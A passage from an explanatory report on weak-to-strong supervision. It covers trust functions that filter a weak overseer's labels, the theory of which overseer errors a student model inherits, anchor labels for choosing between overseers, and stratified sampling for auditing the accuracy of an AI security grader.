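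In mathematics, the researchers trained trust functions on MATH, which contains competition problems, and applied them to the harder Omni-MATH. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 for three Qwen overseers, and only 68% to 73% of the labels the trust functions kept were right. With the smallest overseer, a 4-billion-parameter student still did well, scoring 22.0% on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 22.9% with true labels and 19.6% with randomly selected weak labels. The filter helped an 8-billion-parameter student less, raising its score from 26.0% to 26.6%. In the Gemma experiment, where confident labels did harm, a trust function trained on grade-school problems brought the Llama student to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels.

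The trust function fails when the format of the task changes. On multiple-choice questions, one trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92, but one trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. Its expected calibration error rose only from 2.6% to 3.4%, because a trust function can be well calibrated on average while giving right and wrong labels nearly the same score.

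A trust function is therefore exposed to the same mismatch as the overseer it checks. If the company trained a trust function on the grader's old cases, only 5% of those cases would concern security, and the trust function might be least reliable on the same cases as the grader.

Some true labels from the pool can help to set the filter's cut-off. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the lowest threshold at which

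observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

is no more than a chosen limit, such as 10%. Here n is the number of labelled cases that score above the threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than the formula gives. With δ = 5%, meeting the 10% limit takes 150 labelled cases above the threshold even if none of their labels is wrong. In the researchers' example, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the pool. At that rate, about 930 random labels would be needed to get 150 above it. The guarantee also applies strictly only to a threshold fixed in advance, so a developer who tries many thresholds needs a larger margin.

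### Which errors reach the student

Even if a developer knew how accurate each overseer was on the pool, that wouldn't settle which one to use. Li and Cai show that an overseer's value depends on which of its errors the student can represent. Their main case is a student that fits a linear rule to fixed features by least squares, as when a developer trains only the last layer. With an unlimited pool, this student copies the part of the overseer's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. Its mean squared error is

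A + (the part of the overseer's error that the student can represent)

where A is the error it would make even with true labels.

Suppose A is 2 and the overseer's mean squared error is 5, made up of one part of 4 and another of 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 3, which is lower than the overseer's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6.

Unlabelled data can't always show which situation applies. In Li and Cai's example, each case has three features, u, z and v, and each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Two overseers give the labels

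overseer 1: 2u + z + v

overseer 2: −2u + z − v

so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The right answer is either ½u + v or its exact opposite, −½u − v. The cases, the weak labels and the students are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can tell them apart. The mean squared errors are:

| | Right answer is ½u + v | Right answer is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
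| Student of overseer 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Overseer 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of overseer 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Choosing the wrong overseer nearly doubles the student's error. Choosing the overseer with the larger weak-to-strong gain would also be a mistake. If the right answer is ½u + v, overseer 2's student improves on its teacher by 3 and overseer 1's student does worse than its teacher by 1, but overseer 1's student is still more accurate.

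A developer who can't tell the worlds apart could hedge by averaging the two overseers' labels. The student then learns z and has an error of 2.25 in both worlds. The best mixture gives one overseer a weight of 5/8 and the other 3/8, which lowers the error to 2, but which overseer should get the larger weight depends on the world. No method that uses only unlabelled data, including RAVEN's learned weights, can make that choice reliably here without a further assumption.

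### How anchor labels settle the choice

An anchor label is a true label bought for a case in the pool. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two students' predictions and y for the right answer. The first student's mean squared error minus the second's is

average of s₁² − average of s₂² − 2 × average of y(s₁ − s₂)

The first two averages require no true labels, and both are 5 in the example. To estimate the third, the developer multiplies each anchor label by the difference between the students' predictions and averages the products. The true average is 2 in one world and −2 in the other. The individual products have a standard deviation of 4, so with 16 anchors the true average is two standard errors from zero, which is usually enough to identify the world. Comparing the students' squared errors directly on the anchors would take 32 anchors to be as reliable, because it would use scarce labelled cases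 to re-estimate the first two averages, which can already be estimated from unlabelled cases.

For a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student will beat its overseer, the number of anchors needed is proportional to

(noise variance) / (margin)²

so halving the margin between the options quadruples the number. For choosing weights among several overseers, Li and Cai show that n anchors keep the student's expected excess error over the best weighting to at most

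v²d / n

Here v² is an upper limit on the mean square of the labels, after subtracting any part of the right answer that is already known, and d is the number of independent differences between the candidate students that remain unresolved. However many features the student has, d is at most the number of overseers minus one. If v² = 1 and there are four overseers, 60 anchors limit the expected excess to 0.05.

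The number of anchors needed also depends on how much the decisions overlap. Li and Cai simulated many yes-or-no decisions at once and measured how many anchors it took to get every decision right 90% of the time. When the decisions all depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 anchors were enough for anything from 2 to 256 decisions. When they depended on independent quantities, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

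These results cover squared loss and linear students that all learn in the same way. Fine-tuning a whole language model fits the theory only approximately, and all the experiments used synthetic data. The theory also takes the overseers' errors as given, without modeling how the training mix produced them. A developer can therefore use it to decide what to measure after the mix changes, but not to predict how much damage the change will do.

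### How many labels an audit needs

Anchor labels can also measure label accuracy directly. If a developer buys true labels for n randomly chosen cases and the overseer is right on a share a of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 200 anchors and an accuracy of 80%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. But a group that makes up 5% of the pool will get only about ten of the anchors. If the overseer is right on eight of the ten, the same formula gives a margin of about 25 points. Wilson's interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 49% to 94%, so the audit would hardly distinguish a good overseer from one that guesses between two answers.

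Random anchors may miss very rare groups entirely. The chance that 200 random anchors include no case from a group with a 1% share is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Li and Cai's theory includes a term for errors in regions that random anchors never reach. These errors can persist even if the true labels contain no noise.

Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of anchors from each group in advance. The table shows the margins of error for 200 anchors if the overseer is 80% accurate in both groups.

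| Anchors from the 5% group | Anchors from the rest | Margin for the 5% group | Margin for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 (simple random sample) | About 190 | 25 points | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 150 | 11 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Moving 40 anchors to the small group more than halves its margin of error but adds only about half a point to the pool's margin.

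The developer then has to weight each group's result by its share of the pool. Suppose the overseer is right on 60 of 100 anchors from the small group and 81 of 100 from the rest. The raw average is 70.5%, but it gives the small group a weight of 50% instead of 5%. The correct estimate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 81%, or about 80%.

Besides topic, a developer can group cases by the overseer's confidence, disagreement among several overseers, or trust score, and collect more anchors where errors seem likely. As long as the anchors are random within each group and the weights are right, a poor warning sign makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Some anchors should still go to cases that raise no warning, because only true labels can reveal the errors there.

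The anchors can also be used to train an audit model, a small model that predicts where the overseer is right. According to *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, this can be much simpler than learning the right answers from scratch. For example, if the overseer is equally reliable everywhere, the audit model has only one number to estimate. The audit model resembles a trust function, but it learns from the pool itself.

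Reusing anchors from an earlier pool is riskier. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines cases where the share of right answers differs between the set used to measure a judge's errors and the set being evaluated. Corrections that assume a given verdict is right equally often in both sets are sensitive to this difference. Under label shift, a developer can reuse an overseer's sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of its flags that are right.

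All of this assumes that someone can supply correct labels. The company might get them from a security expert who spends a day on each change, or from a record of which merged changes later caused a breach. If the expert reads quickly through a sample in which flaws are rare, the low-prevalence effect applies to the anchors too, and the audit may count flaws the grader missed as correct passes.
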